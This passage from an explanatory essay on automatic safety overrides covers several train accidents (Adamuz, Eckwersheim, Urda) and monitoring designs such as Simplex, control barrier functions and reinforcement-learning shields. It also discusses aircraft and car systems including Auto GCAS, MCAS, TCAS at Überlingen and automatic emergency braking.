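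The signalling records show the track circuits becoming occupied one by one as the train advanced. The earth on the track had not made the block register as occupied, so TVM did not signal the driver to slow down.

Within 16 seconds of the impact, the on-board equipment automatically commanded the emergency brake three more times, once because the driver was no longer working the vigilance control. The train took 40 seconds and 1,635 m to stop. It decelerated at about 2 m/s² on average, roughly twice the rate of a normal emergency stop, presumably because the derailed wheels were dragging along the track.

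The derailment also made the circuits on the opposite track read as occupied, and the signalling immediately closed that track without human intervention. Staff in the control centre took longer to understand what had happened. Their first alert, at 7:32, was a request to take the damaged hot-box detector out of service. The procedure for that limited trains to 230 km/h, so the controller tried twice to radio the limit to the driver, who was lying injured in his cab. The driver managed to press the radio alarm, but the crash had damaged its circuits, so it did not go out. Railway staff travelling as passengers reported the derailment by telephone, and the news reached the controller at 7:39.

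Closing the opposite track protects only trains that are still far enough away to stop. A train braking at 1 m/s² from 320 km/h needs about 4 km to stop, a distance it covers in 45 seconds at full speed. The timetable that day had 45 trains across both directions, or about one every 44 minutes each way, so the chance that an oncoming train would be too close to stop was about one in 60. On the Paris–Lyon line at peak times, with 13 trains an hour in each direction, it would be about one in seven.

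The line reopened in September 2020, with a limit of 80 km/h around the site. Repairs took three months, and setting up continuous slope monitoring and other precautions took another three and a half.

### Adamuz, 18 January 2026

At Adamuz, in southern Spain, a high-speed train run by the private operator Iryo derailed on a broken rail, and an oncoming Alvia train run by the state operator Renfe hit it. Forty-six people died.

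The line uses LZB, a cab-signalling system of German origin that, like TVM, supervises speed and can apply the brakes. A note of 10 March by CIAF (2026), Spain's rail accident investigation commission, reconstructs the sequence from the trains' recorders and the signalling log:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:43:33 | An alarm on the Iryo train, probably already derailed, applies its brakes at 204 km/h |
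| 19:43:37 | The signalling loses confirmation that a set of points is in position, probably because derailed cars have hit it |
| 19:43:38 | The signal for the Alvia turns red, and LZB applies its emergency brake at 216 km/h |
| 19:43:44 | The Alvia's recorder stops at 204 km/h, presumably on impact |

LZB reacted within about a second of the damage to the points. But the Alvia was travelling at 216 km/h and needed about 1.8 km to stop, and it collided after only about 350 m. The warning also depended on the derailed cars hitting the points, so, as at Ingenheim, the signalling detected a consequence of the accident rather than its cause.

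The rail had probably been broken since the evening before the accident. *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) describes the evidence in a report by AITAT, the authority that replaced CIAF. At 21:47 on 17 January, just after a train had passed, the voltage in the track circuit fell from 2.182 to 1.540 volts. It stayed there until the accident, about 22 hours and 47 trains later. The voltage on the neighbouring track did not change in this way, so weather is an unlikely explanation.

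In January, CIAF (2026) had found physical evidence that the break came before the derailment. The wheels of the Iryo train had notches, and so did the right-hand wheels of three trains that had passed earlier.

The track circuit recorded a change but did not report the block as occupied, because the break had reduced the voltage by 29% and crossing the threshold would have taken a fall of 54%. According to Ara's *The Adamuz track broke 22 hours before the accident*, the infrastructure manager, Adif, said that the threshold was 1 volt and that the circuit was meant to locate trains, not to find broken rails. Of 19 drivers who passed over the site after the voltage fell, only one felt a jolt.

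A rail can break without interrupting the circuit because the fastenings initially hold the broken ends in place. Each passing train then makes the damage worse. Detection also depends on the type of circuit. According to *La Guardia Civil señala que Adif sabía desde 1992 que su sistema* (Alba, 2026), a Civil Guard report of November 2026 concluded that the line's configuration could not reveal a break in the outer rail, where this one occurred, and that the railway had known this since the line opened in 1992. The circuit probably could not detect such a break because the outer rail was connected to other conductors, which could carry current around the gap.

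By Adif's own figures, track circuits detected only 18 of the 44 broken rails on Spanish high-speed lines since 2017. Infrastructure workers found 17 and drivers reported nine. *Adif sabía que había riesgo "catastrófico" de que el sistema no detectara* (Diario de Navarra, 2026) reports that Adif received a written warning in 2024 that undetected breaks posed a "catastrophic" risk. The 41% detection rate may not apply to French lines, whose circuits differ, but it is a reason not to rely on broken-rail detection, which is a useful side effect of the circuits.

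Raising the voltage threshold would be a crude remedy. Wet ballast also lets current leak between the rails, which lowers the voltage, so a block might read as occupied whenever it rained. A program that looked for sudden, lasting drops could have done better at Adamuz, because the drop there began just after a train had passed and affected only one track. How well it would work elsewhere depends on how often harmless faults produce the same pattern.

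Before its final report, AITAT recommended measures to detect breaks between one train and the next, as El Español's *La AITAT cree que el choque de Adamuz fue por una* (2026) reported.

The cause of the break is less certain. The rail broke at a join between a section from 1989 and one from 2023, according to RTVE's *Un informe de la Guardia Civil refuerza la hipótesis de un fallo* (2026). López-Carrasco's *Crisis del sistema ferroviario* (2026) reports that the court's experts see bad workmanship in the weld, sinking ground and dynamic forces from movement of the rail as possible causes. The Civil Guard at first found nothing irregular in the welding. By November it had found no record of measurements and could not confirm that anyone had inspected the weld, according to El Español's *La Guardia Civil no puede acreditar que la soldadura fuera revisada* (2026). A weakening weld conducts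 electricity normally, so inspection is the main defence until the weld breaks.

### Eckwersheim, 14 November 2015

The TGV that derailed at Eckwersheim, near Strasbourg, was going too fast. TVM is designed to prevent this, but the train was on a test run with speed supervision switched off.

Before a new line opens, engineers run trains on it faster than the future speed limits, usually by 10%. COVIT would have interrupted such tests, so the test team ran without it. The crew had to follow a schedule of test speeds themselves.

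The train had to slow from 330 km/h to 176 km/h before a curve with a radius of 945 m. BEA-TT found that the crew planned to apply the pneumatic brakes at kilometre 402, 1,809 m before the lower limit began. Slowing from 330 to 176 km/h in that distance requires a deceleration of

b = (91.7² − 48.9²) / (2 × 1,809) ≈ 1.66 m/s²

That is well above the roughly 1.2 m/s² that European rules let designers assume from the wheels' grip at 300 km/h. The plan relied on the electric brake to slow the train beforehand. To brake at 1 m/s² from kilometre 402, the train would have needed to slow to about 280 km/h by that point.

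The train was still doing 330 km/h. The senior crew member had devised the braking plan, but he and the others had misunderstood each other, and the driver had released the electric brake. An intercom call then distracted the senior crew member, and he did not see that the brake was off. BEA-TT judged that the plan itself was also unsuitable and based on faulty reasoning.

The train entered the curve at 255 km/h, according to BEA-TT. SNCF had initially put its speed at derailment at 243 km/h. At 255 km/h, the sideways acceleration was about twice what it would have been at 176 km/h. Of the 53 people on board, 11 died and 21 were seriously injured.

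SYSTRA organised the tests, and SNCF supplied the driving crew. BEA-TT's six recommendations cover the rules for approving high-speed lines, risk analysis before tests, the qualifications of test crews, their tools and methods, the organisation of test campaigns, and cab recordings. BEA-TT also asked for "catch-up loops", checks that would catch a crew's mistake in time. SNCF suspended high-speed tests and barred anyone outside the test teams from the trains.

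A speed supervisor with every limit raised by 10% could have been one such check. It would have let the crew exceed the normal limits, as the planned tests required, but would have braked the train once it was too fast for the curve.

A similar accident happened in passenger service at Santiago de Compostela, in north-western Spain, on 24 July 2013. An Alvia train entered a curve with a limit of 80 km/h at about 179 km/h and derailed, killing 79 people. The driver had been on the phone with a member of the on-board staff. The operator had switched off the train's ETCS equipment after faults the year before, and the trackside ETCS ended before the curve in any case. The simpler system still in use did not check the train's speed on the approach.

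### Why trains have isolation switches

If faulty equipment could not be isolated, a train stopped by a fail-safe system would have to wait for a technician or a rescue locomotive. Hundreds of passengers might be stuck in a tunnel, and the train would be an obstacle to others, as at Wenzhou.

One of the two switches on TVM trains isolates a single processing chain and leaves the override working. The other bypasses the Q-SIG relay, which removes the automatic braking. ETCS has an isolation mode that disconnects the on-board equipment from the brakes and leaves the driver responsible for the train's safety.

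Drivers normally operate these switches themselves, but only after a fault and in contact with the traffic controller. Many switches have a seal that shows maintenance staff whether anyone has used them. While the system is off, the rules require low speed or an empty track ahead to make up for the lost protection. In the United States, a train whose PTC fails on the way may continue at restricted speed, which lets the driver stop within half the distance visible ahead, or it may follow the lineside signals at reduced speed. It may go faster only once the crew has reported the failure and the railway is keeping other trains off the track ahead.

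Drivers can also switch off an intervention they find inconvenient. On 7 March 2015, near Wootton Bassett in England, the driver of a steam-hauled charter train failed to acknowledge a warning in time, and the brakes came on. To avoid stopping, the crew broke the rules and isolated the equipment, which also disabled TPWS. The train later passed a red signal and stopped across a junction that an express had cleared less than a minute earlier.

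Even rare use of these switches can account for much of the remaining risk. Suppose there would be 10,000 accidents without an override, and that the override prevents 99% of them when it is on but is off 1% of the time. About 99 accidents would still happen with it on and 100 with it off. If it prevented 99.9%, only about 10 would happen with it on, but still 100 with it off. How trains run without the override therefore matters more as the override becomes more effective. This calculation assumes that trains run just as fast with the override off, which the rules on reduced speed are meant to prevent.

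In October 2026, a Renfe high-speed train hit a stationary Iryo train near Urda, south of Madrid, killing at least 69 people. LZB had failed, and Renfe confirmed that its train had authorisation to proceed, according to *Double failure revealed in Toledo train disaster* (González, 2026). The first official report pointed to a chain of failures and a 63 km stretch without protection (Euronews, *Primer informe de Urda*, 2026), and put the collision speed between 140 and 200 km/h (Bustos, *AITAT details Urda accident in first report*, 2026).

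With a reaction time of 3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², a train needs about 870 m to stop from 140 km/h and 1.7 km from 200 km/h. Without cab signalling, a driver could safely run at those speeds only if someone else had made sure the track was empty. The train would have taken more than two hours to cover the 63 km at 30 km/h, slow enough to stop within the distance the driver could see, compared with 19 minutes at 200 km/h. That difference puts pressure on controllers and drivers to go faster, although investigators have not established that it influenced anyone at Urda.

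When RTVE published *Por qué reanudó la marcha el AVE o el fallo* (2026), it was still unclear why the Renfe train had set off again. Sáiz-Pardo (2026) reported in *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* that another driver had refused an incorrect instruction to run at normal speed. According to El Español, the controllers conceded that the driver was right.

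## What must be true for an automatic override to work?

The override was out of service near Urda. At Ingenheim it was working but had no data about the earth on the track. Control theory describes what an override needs in any machine that has a monitor and some way of reaching safety.

### Allowed states and safe states

A monitor measures the state of a machine, written x. For a train, x consists of the distance D to the danger and the speed v. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish allowed states from safe states. A state is safe only if the machine can stay within the allowed states from then on. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but the state isn't safe because the car cannot stop in time. An action that breaks no rule now can therefore still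 lead to a point from which disaster is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

An override therefore needs a fallback controller, a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the monitor detects danger. It also needs a function h(x) that is positive as long as the fallback controller can still reach the safe state. Control has to switch before h(x) falls to zero. For a train, the fallback is the emergency brake, and

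h = D − vτ − v²/2b

Here h is the distance to the danger minus the stopping distance, so it is the length of track that would be left if the train braked immediately. The symbol τ now stands for the delay before the brakes take hold.

With a delay of 3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², a train at 300 km/h needs 3,722 m to stop. If the danger is 5,000 m ahead, the margin h is 1,278 m. At constant speed h falls by 83 m every second, so the override has about 15 seconds to act. It should act slightly early, because h falls by 17 m between checks if the computer checks five times a second. Once the brakes take effect, h stops falling, since the distance to the danger and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate. But braking doesn't increase h, so if h is already −200 m when the override acts, the train will run 200 m past the danger point.

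*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for finding h for other machines. Engineers choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and predict the path the machine would follow from its present state. The smallest margin from danger along that path is h. A braking train is closest to the danger when it has stopped, which gives the formula above. More complicated machines usually need a simulation, and the calculation becomes harder as the number of variables grows.

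TVM's on-board computer does not need to calculate h, because the limit can also take the form of a speed. Setting h to zero and solving for v gives

v = −bτ + √(b²τ² + 2bD)

At 1,500 m from the danger, the result is 187 km/h. In the example of trains A and B, train B could enter the last 1,500 m block before its stop at 170 km/h, or 185 km/h with the assumed tolerance. The results are close partly by luck, since the calculated speed depends on the value chosen for b. But the example shows how a speed code can carry the result of the stopping calculation, so that the train only has to compare two speeds.

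### How errors move the switching point

Nobody knows D, v or b exactly. If an error makes h look larger than it is, the brakes come on too late. The table shows how much earlier they must come on to offset some typical errors, starting from the same 3-second delay and 1 m/s² deceleration.

| Error | At 300 km/h | At 150 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is 50 m closer than measured | 50 m | 50 m |
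| The brakes take 1 s longer to act | 83 m | 42 m |
| The train is 2.58% faster than measured | 188 m | 49 m |
| The deceleration is 10% lower than assumed | 386 m | 96 m |
| The deceleration is 25% lower than assumed | 1,157 m | 289 m |

The speed error of 2.58% comes from the European Railway Agency's high-speed example. An error in D has the same effect at any speed, but doubling the speed roughly quadruples the effect of a given percentage error in v or b. Weak brakes are by far the largest problem.

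Engineers add margins by replacing each measured value with a pessimistic one. ETCS assumes the train is moving at the highest speed consistent with the measurement. If the train is accelerating when the computer commands the brakes, ETCS also allows for the speed it may gain before they take hold. If these assumptions are too pessimistic, the override only acts earlier than necessary. On a busy line, however, larger margins limit how closely trains can follow one another. At 300 km/h, each extra kilometre adds 12 seconds to the headway.

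Empty track can also provide a margin. A TGV whose brakes needed 4,500 m to stop it from 300 km/h would need about 1,700 m from 185 km/h, so it would overrun a 1,500 m block by about 200 m. A spare block between trains would cover this overrun.

According to the European Railway Agency, people often confuse two probabilities. One is the probability that the on-board equipment fails to command the brakes when it should, for which the target is one failure in a billion hours. The other, expressed as a separate confidence level, is the probability that the brakes then deliver the deceleration the computer assumed. Even equipment that always commands the brakes correctly cannot protect a train whose brakes are weaker than the computer assumed.

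TVM depends on such a model too. EPSF requires a study showing that each new type of train's braking is compatible with TVM's speed tables. If some brakes are out of action, b falls and the tables no longer match the train's braking. The dual-standard equipment therefore has a setting for the number of bogies (wheel assemblies) with isolated brakes. The computer uses it to enforce a lower maximum speed, so the display may show a TVM limit of 320 km/h while a red arc around the speedometer marks the train's reduced limit of 160 km/h. On trains with the older TVM 430 equipment, the driver has to apply the restriction from the rulebook.

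### Simplex

Computer scientists reached a similar design while working out how to use software too complicated to verify. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois explained this design, called the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

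*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is unverified and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or alter any. A checker then reads through the result to see whether it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting. The final list is therefore always sorted correctly, whatever mistakes the fast program contains.

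There is seldom a single correct steering or braking command for a program to check against, so Simplex checks the state the command would lead to. If the simple controller might not be able to recover from that state, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise it lets the command through, even if nobody can tell whether it is a good one. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft should always fly within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

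The unverified component can also be a person. Sha gives the example of a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine, and a train driver is in the same position under TVM.

A Simplex monitor must intervene whenever the machine is about to leave the range of states from which engineers have shown that the simple fallback controller can recover. If that range is small, the monitor will intervene even where a better fallback would have coped. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) widens the range by giving a mobile robot several fallback controllers to switch between. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and also when its main controller had learned by imitating examples.

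### Control barrier functions

Simplex hands over control at a single moment. A control barrier function instead limits how fast h may fall, and allows less as h approaches zero. At every moment, the machine must have a command available for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, a program picks the one closest to what the main controller asked for.

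Suppose α(h) is 0.05h per second and the train is running at 300 km/h. Without braking, h falls by 83 m per second, which the condition permits until h reaches 1,667 m. If the train were still at 300 km/h when h reached 1,000 m, it would have to brake at 0.39 m/s² or more. At 500 m the minimum would be 0.68 m/s², and at zero it would be 0.97 m/s², just within the brakes' limit of 1 m/s². The train therefore starts braking earlier and more gently than under Simplex.

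The choice of h matters more than the choice of α. For adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed unless it gets too close to the one in front, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) starts with h = D − 1.8v. This is the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour. At 108 km/h, h reaches zero at a gap of 54 m. If the vehicle ahead were stationary, the condition would then require a deceleration of 16.7 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. The formula leaves out the limits of the brakes, a problem the train's formula avoids because it includes b from the start. In the paper's simulation, with a moving car ahead, the controlled car exceeded typical comfort limits for acceleration and braking, so the paper goes on to refine h.

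Noise and modelling errors can still push a machine out of its safe states. Ames and colleagues show that a controller of this kind will return it to them if a suitable command exists. A car slightly too close to the one in front can drop back, but a train that has passed its last braking point has no such command, so it depends entirely on safety margins.

Jäger and colleagues point out that filters of this type can also chatter, switching rapidly between intervening and not intervening. TVM avoids this because the driver has to reset the safety circuit after an intervention, and EPSF allows the reset only once a warning lamp has gone out.

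### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some errors are too harmful to learn from. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues therefore add a shield, computed in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions at each step or replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe.

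Imagine a car moving along a row of squares towards a cliff. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by one square per step. At speed 3 it needs three free squares to stop, since it moves two squares, then one, then none. With six squares left, the shield lets it brake or keep its speed but not accelerate. With three left, it must brake. The computer works backwards from the cliff to find these rules, which are a coarse version of the stopping-distance formula.

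The model can be simple, but it must include everything that the real environment might do. If the road could be icy, the model must allow for the car sometimes failing to slow down. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the method in small simulated worlds, one with a slippery cliff and one with an adversary that tries to catch the learner. The software generates the model automatically and calculates the shield once, before training. Because the shield accounts for the adversary's worst possible moves, the learner can concentrate on its task. Automatic generation requires a simulated world whose rules a program can read, so for a real road, somebody has to write the model and justify it.

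### What the methods assume

| Method | What happens near the limit | What the designers must know |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A simple controller takes over | The states from which that controller can recover |
| Control barrier function | A filter changes the command as little as possible | The equations of motion and the limits of the brakes or motors |
| Shielding | The shield removes or replaces unsafe actions | A model covering everything the environment might do |
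| TVM | The emergency brake comes on | The track data and the braking performance of the trains |

An automatic override does not need a model of the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the same safety mechanism works for a human, a conventional program or a neural network, and that engineers need not verify it again when the main controller changes. This makes overrides attractive for learned controllers, whose inner workings are hard to analyse. But the safety guarantee no longer holds if the real machine differs significantly from the model of it. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with an override.

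Recent work on learned controllers has removed some obstacles but not the need for a model. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies Simplex to deep learning in two systems and finds that designers have to tailor the switching rule to each one. Some methods also require a Lyapunov function for the main controller, a quantity that keeps decreasing as the machine settles and so proves that it is stable. Adhikary and Dey (2026) note that such a function is hard to find for a learned controller.

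One way round this is to predict the machine's behaviour while it is running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes calculating in real time which states the machine could reach next, and withdrawing a learned controller's authority when monitoring no longer justifies it. The fallback that then takes over only has to keep the machine safe, so it can be less capable than the learned controller. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares the states in which three fallback-based filters leave the main controller alone.

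If a neural network estimates D from camera images, its error may have no dependable upper bound, so engineers cannot choose a margin as they can for a speed sensor. A second copy of the network helps little, as with duplicated software. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, which have fewer failures in common.

### Six conditions

The switching rule can fail in the measurement, the threshold, the fallback, the timing, or the separation between monitor and controller. To guarantee safety against a particular danger, an override must therefore meet six conditions.

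1. The danger is measurable. The monitor can calculate h only from data that it receives. TVM detects other trains through the track circuits and uses three independent signals for its own train's speed.

2. The threshold is known in advance. Finding it by experiment would mean crossing it. TVM's engineers set the limits for each block beforehand, from the track data and the braking performance of the trains.

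3. A safe state exists. The machine must be able to stay there without further help from the main controller. A train under TVM stops, and the track circuits keep a stop code in the block behind it.

4. There is time to reach the safe state. When the danger first becomes known, h must still be positive. TVM spreads its braking sequence over 7.5 km at 300 km/h, while an emergency stop takes 3.5 to 4.5 km.

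5. The monitor does not share the controller's faults. Otherwise both can fail at the same moment. TVM's speed supervision keeps working when the driver falls asleep or misreads the display.

6. The controller does not work against the monitor. A TVM driver cannot alter the codes in the rails and has every reason to want the train to stop before a collision.

The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because the theory assumes that the controller can act only through its commands. It covers any command, however reckless, so a driver who accelerates towards a stationary train does not defeat the override. It does not cover a controller that can change the measurements, the threshold or the switch. Sha similarly requires that faults in Simplex's complex software cannot corrupt the simple part. On a train, the weak point is the isolation switch, which the crew used at Wootton Bassett. The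 dual-standard TVM equipment has an indicator, separate from the main display, that shows when at least one safety device is isolated.

TVM also only partly meets the fifth condition, because its display and its speed supervision rely on the same code from the track. La Milesse exposed the same weakness in ETCS.

The conditions must be checked separately for each danger, not once for the whole machine. TVM meets them for a train standing in the next block but not for a collapsed slope. At Ingenheim, with the same delay and deceleration as before, h was about −3.2 km when the driver first saw the collapsed earth.

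An override that doesn't meet every condition can still help. At Adamuz, automatic braking removed about 11% of the Alvia's kinetic energy before its recorder stopped. The vigilance device is only a crude test of a driver's fitness, but it stopped the train at Crisenoy.

A very cautious threshold is not enough either. It makes the first five conditions easier to meet but causes more needless stops, and people who experience many of them are more likely to use the isolation switch.

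## Do automatic overrides work on aircraft and cars, which have no track?

TVM receives its information about danger from the track. An aircraft or a car has to get this information from on-board sensors or a stored map, and a safe state is harder to define for either of them. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops on a motorway has no signalling to hold back the traffic behind it. Whether an override can meet the six conditions without a track depends heavily on the type of danger. Terrain is one of the easier dangers to handle because it doesn't move, so a stored map can show where it is.

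### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, calls crashing an undamaged aircraft the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. Some pilots become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. Others lose consciousness in a hard turn, typically for ten seconds or more, and cannot respond to a warning.

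The system calculates the escape path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g. Many times a second, it compares this path with a terrain profile, which it builds from a stored map by taking the highest ground around the path and adding a margin for errors. When the path is about to touch the profile, the computer rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

A simple version of the margin has the same form as the train's:

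h = H − vτ sin γ − v²(1 − cos γ)/a

where H is the height above the terrain profile, v the speed, γ the angle of the dive, τ the time needed to roll upright and a the acceleration that bends the flight path upwards. The second term is the height lost before the pull-up starts. The third is the height lost during it, when the aircraft follows an arc of radius v²/a.

An aircraft in a 45° dive at 900 km/h loses 177 m of height if it takes 1 second to roll upright. A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to bend the path after subtracting the effect of gravity, so the pull-up uses another 467 m. The computer therefore has to act by 644 m above the ground, less than 4 seconds before impact.

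If the system acted much earlier, it would be useless to a fighter pilot, who dives at targets and flies low through valleys on purpose. Flight tests suggested that pilots do not find a recovery a nuisance if it begins within about 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. By then, a pilot who had seen the danger would already have pulled up. In the example, 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 270 m of height. Shortly before the takeover, two chevrons on the pilot's display move towards each other, so a pilot who is awake can act first.

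Having several escape routes also helps. NASA has tested a version for small drones that can turn left or right as well as climb, so it can wait to intervene until the last of the three routes is about to close.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Neither source dates its figure, so Lockheed Martin's may include one later save. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

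These counts are more direct evidence than an accident-free record. The system waits so long to act that almost every genuine activation comes seconds before a crash would have happened. The claim that it could prevent 98% of such crashes is only an estimate by the laboratory that developed the system.

Climbing away keeps the aircraft safe only temporarily, since someone still has to fly it before the fuel runs out. That has been long enough for pilots who fainted. Popular Science describes two cases over Nevada in which the system took over at about 790 m and 1,220 m. According to the Air Force Safety Center, both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

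Unlike a train driver facing COVIT, the pilot can override Auto GCAS, as Defence Blog notes. The designers ranked avoiding harm first, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing collisions third. An unwanted pull-up could make the aircraft hit another in its formation. The system therefore does not intervene if its data become unreliable, whereas TVM would brake. Auto GCAS also does not protect against anything missing from its map, such as a new mast or another aircraft.

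### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function that could repeatedly act in error. The aircraft's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tend to lift the nose further when it is already high. Boeing countered this with the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

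MCAS detected danger from the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Above a certain angle, a wing stalls and loses lift. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If the reading was too high with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5° in a little over 9 seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS started again 5 seconds after they released the switches if the reading was still high.

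On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21° too high because it was miscalibrated. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to about 75° shortly after take-off, while the other showed about 15°. The crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but air loads at high speed made the manual wheel too hard to turn. They restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

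An emergency brake moves a train towards a safe state, but pushing an aircraft's nose down helps only if the aircraft is close to stalling and has height to spare. If it is flying normally near the ground, the same action can be deadly. MCAS did not check which situation the aircraft was in. The angle-of-attack reading of 75° was implausible for an airliner that was still climbing, just as the green light at Denguin was implausible because it came too early.

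Boeing had relied on the pilots to counter an unwanted MCAS activation. It assumed they would respond within about 4 seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved roughly 1.1°. In a simulator, one of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds, long enough for the stabiliser to move the full 2.5°, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On earlier 737s, pilots could stop the stabiliser from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the control column, but this did not work against MCAS.

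A quick response was possible. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew encountered the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the stabiliser motor and finished the flight.

US regulators allowed the aircraft back into service in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS:

| Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|
| Used one sensor | Compares both and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5° or more |
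| Could act repeatedly on the same high reading | Acts once each time the angle becomes high |
| Could build up more nose-down force than the pilots could hold | Always leaves enough control for the pilots to climb by pulling the column |
| Absent from the pilots' manual | In the manual, with compulsory simulator training |

With two sensors, the computer can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which one is wrong. A train can then brake, and the 737 MAX can switch off MCAS, because the aircraft flies safely without it in nearly all conditions. European regulators also wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data, and Boeing agreed to develop one.

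### Two sets of orders over Überlingen

The MCAS crashes are an argument for letting pilots overrule automatic systems, but a collision near the German town of Überlingen is one against.

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will be at its closest. If two aircraft are in danger of colliding, their units coordinate so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. On most aircraft the pilots carry out the instruction themselves.

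On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying mostly children and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at the same altitude. One controller in Zurich was working two positions while technicians serviced the radar and telephone systems.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 23:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
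| 23:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 23:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 23:35:32 | The aircraft collide at about 10,600 m |

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people on board died. TCAS had allowed enough time to avoid the collision. Its initial instruction is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute (7.6 m/s). If both crews had responded after 5 seconds, and one aircraft had climbed while the other descended at that rate for the remaining 31 seconds, the aircraft would have been about 470 m apart vertically.

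The German investigators found that some of the written guidance to pilots did not clearly put TCAS above air traffic control, and the Tupolev's own manual implied that pilots should follow the controller. Japan had already asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to act after two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other in January 2001, when one crew obeyed a controller instead of TCAS.

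ICAO changed its procedures in 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller orders the opposite, and must never manoeuvre against it. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop ordering changes to that aircraft's path. Stall and ground-proximity warnings still take priority over TCAS. A later version of the software is better at reversing its instructions when one crew is not complying.

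TCAS has better information than the controller in the last half-minute. It updates every second and coordinates its instruction with the other aircraft, while the controller sees a slower radar picture and does not know what TCAS has ordered. On the 737 MAX, the pilots had better information than MCAS, because they could see the horizon and a second set of instruments, while MCAS relied on a reading from a single sensor. Always giving priority to the human, or always to the machine, would therefore have been wrong in one of the two cases. Überlingen also shows that somebody has to decide in advance which instruction takes priority, because the crews had 36 seconds and no means of discussing it.

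### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars uses a camera, a radar or both to measure the distance and speed of whatever is ahead. It normally warns the driver and then brakes if the driver does too little.

A car stops much more quickly than a train, and its driver can also steer. The table shows how late a car could start braking at 8 m/s², or start moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s², and still avoid a stationary obstacle, assuming no delay.

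| Speed | Last point for braking | Last point for swerving |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 7 m |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 12 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 25 m |
| 130 km/h | 82 m | 32 m |

Up to about 50 km/h, the computer can wait until the driver can no longer avoid the obstacle and still stop the car in time. At 100 km/h, it has to brake 48 m from the obstacle, even though the driver could still steer around it for another 23 m. Braking that early will sometimes interrupt a driver who was about to change lanes, but if the computer waits until 25 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 70 km/h.

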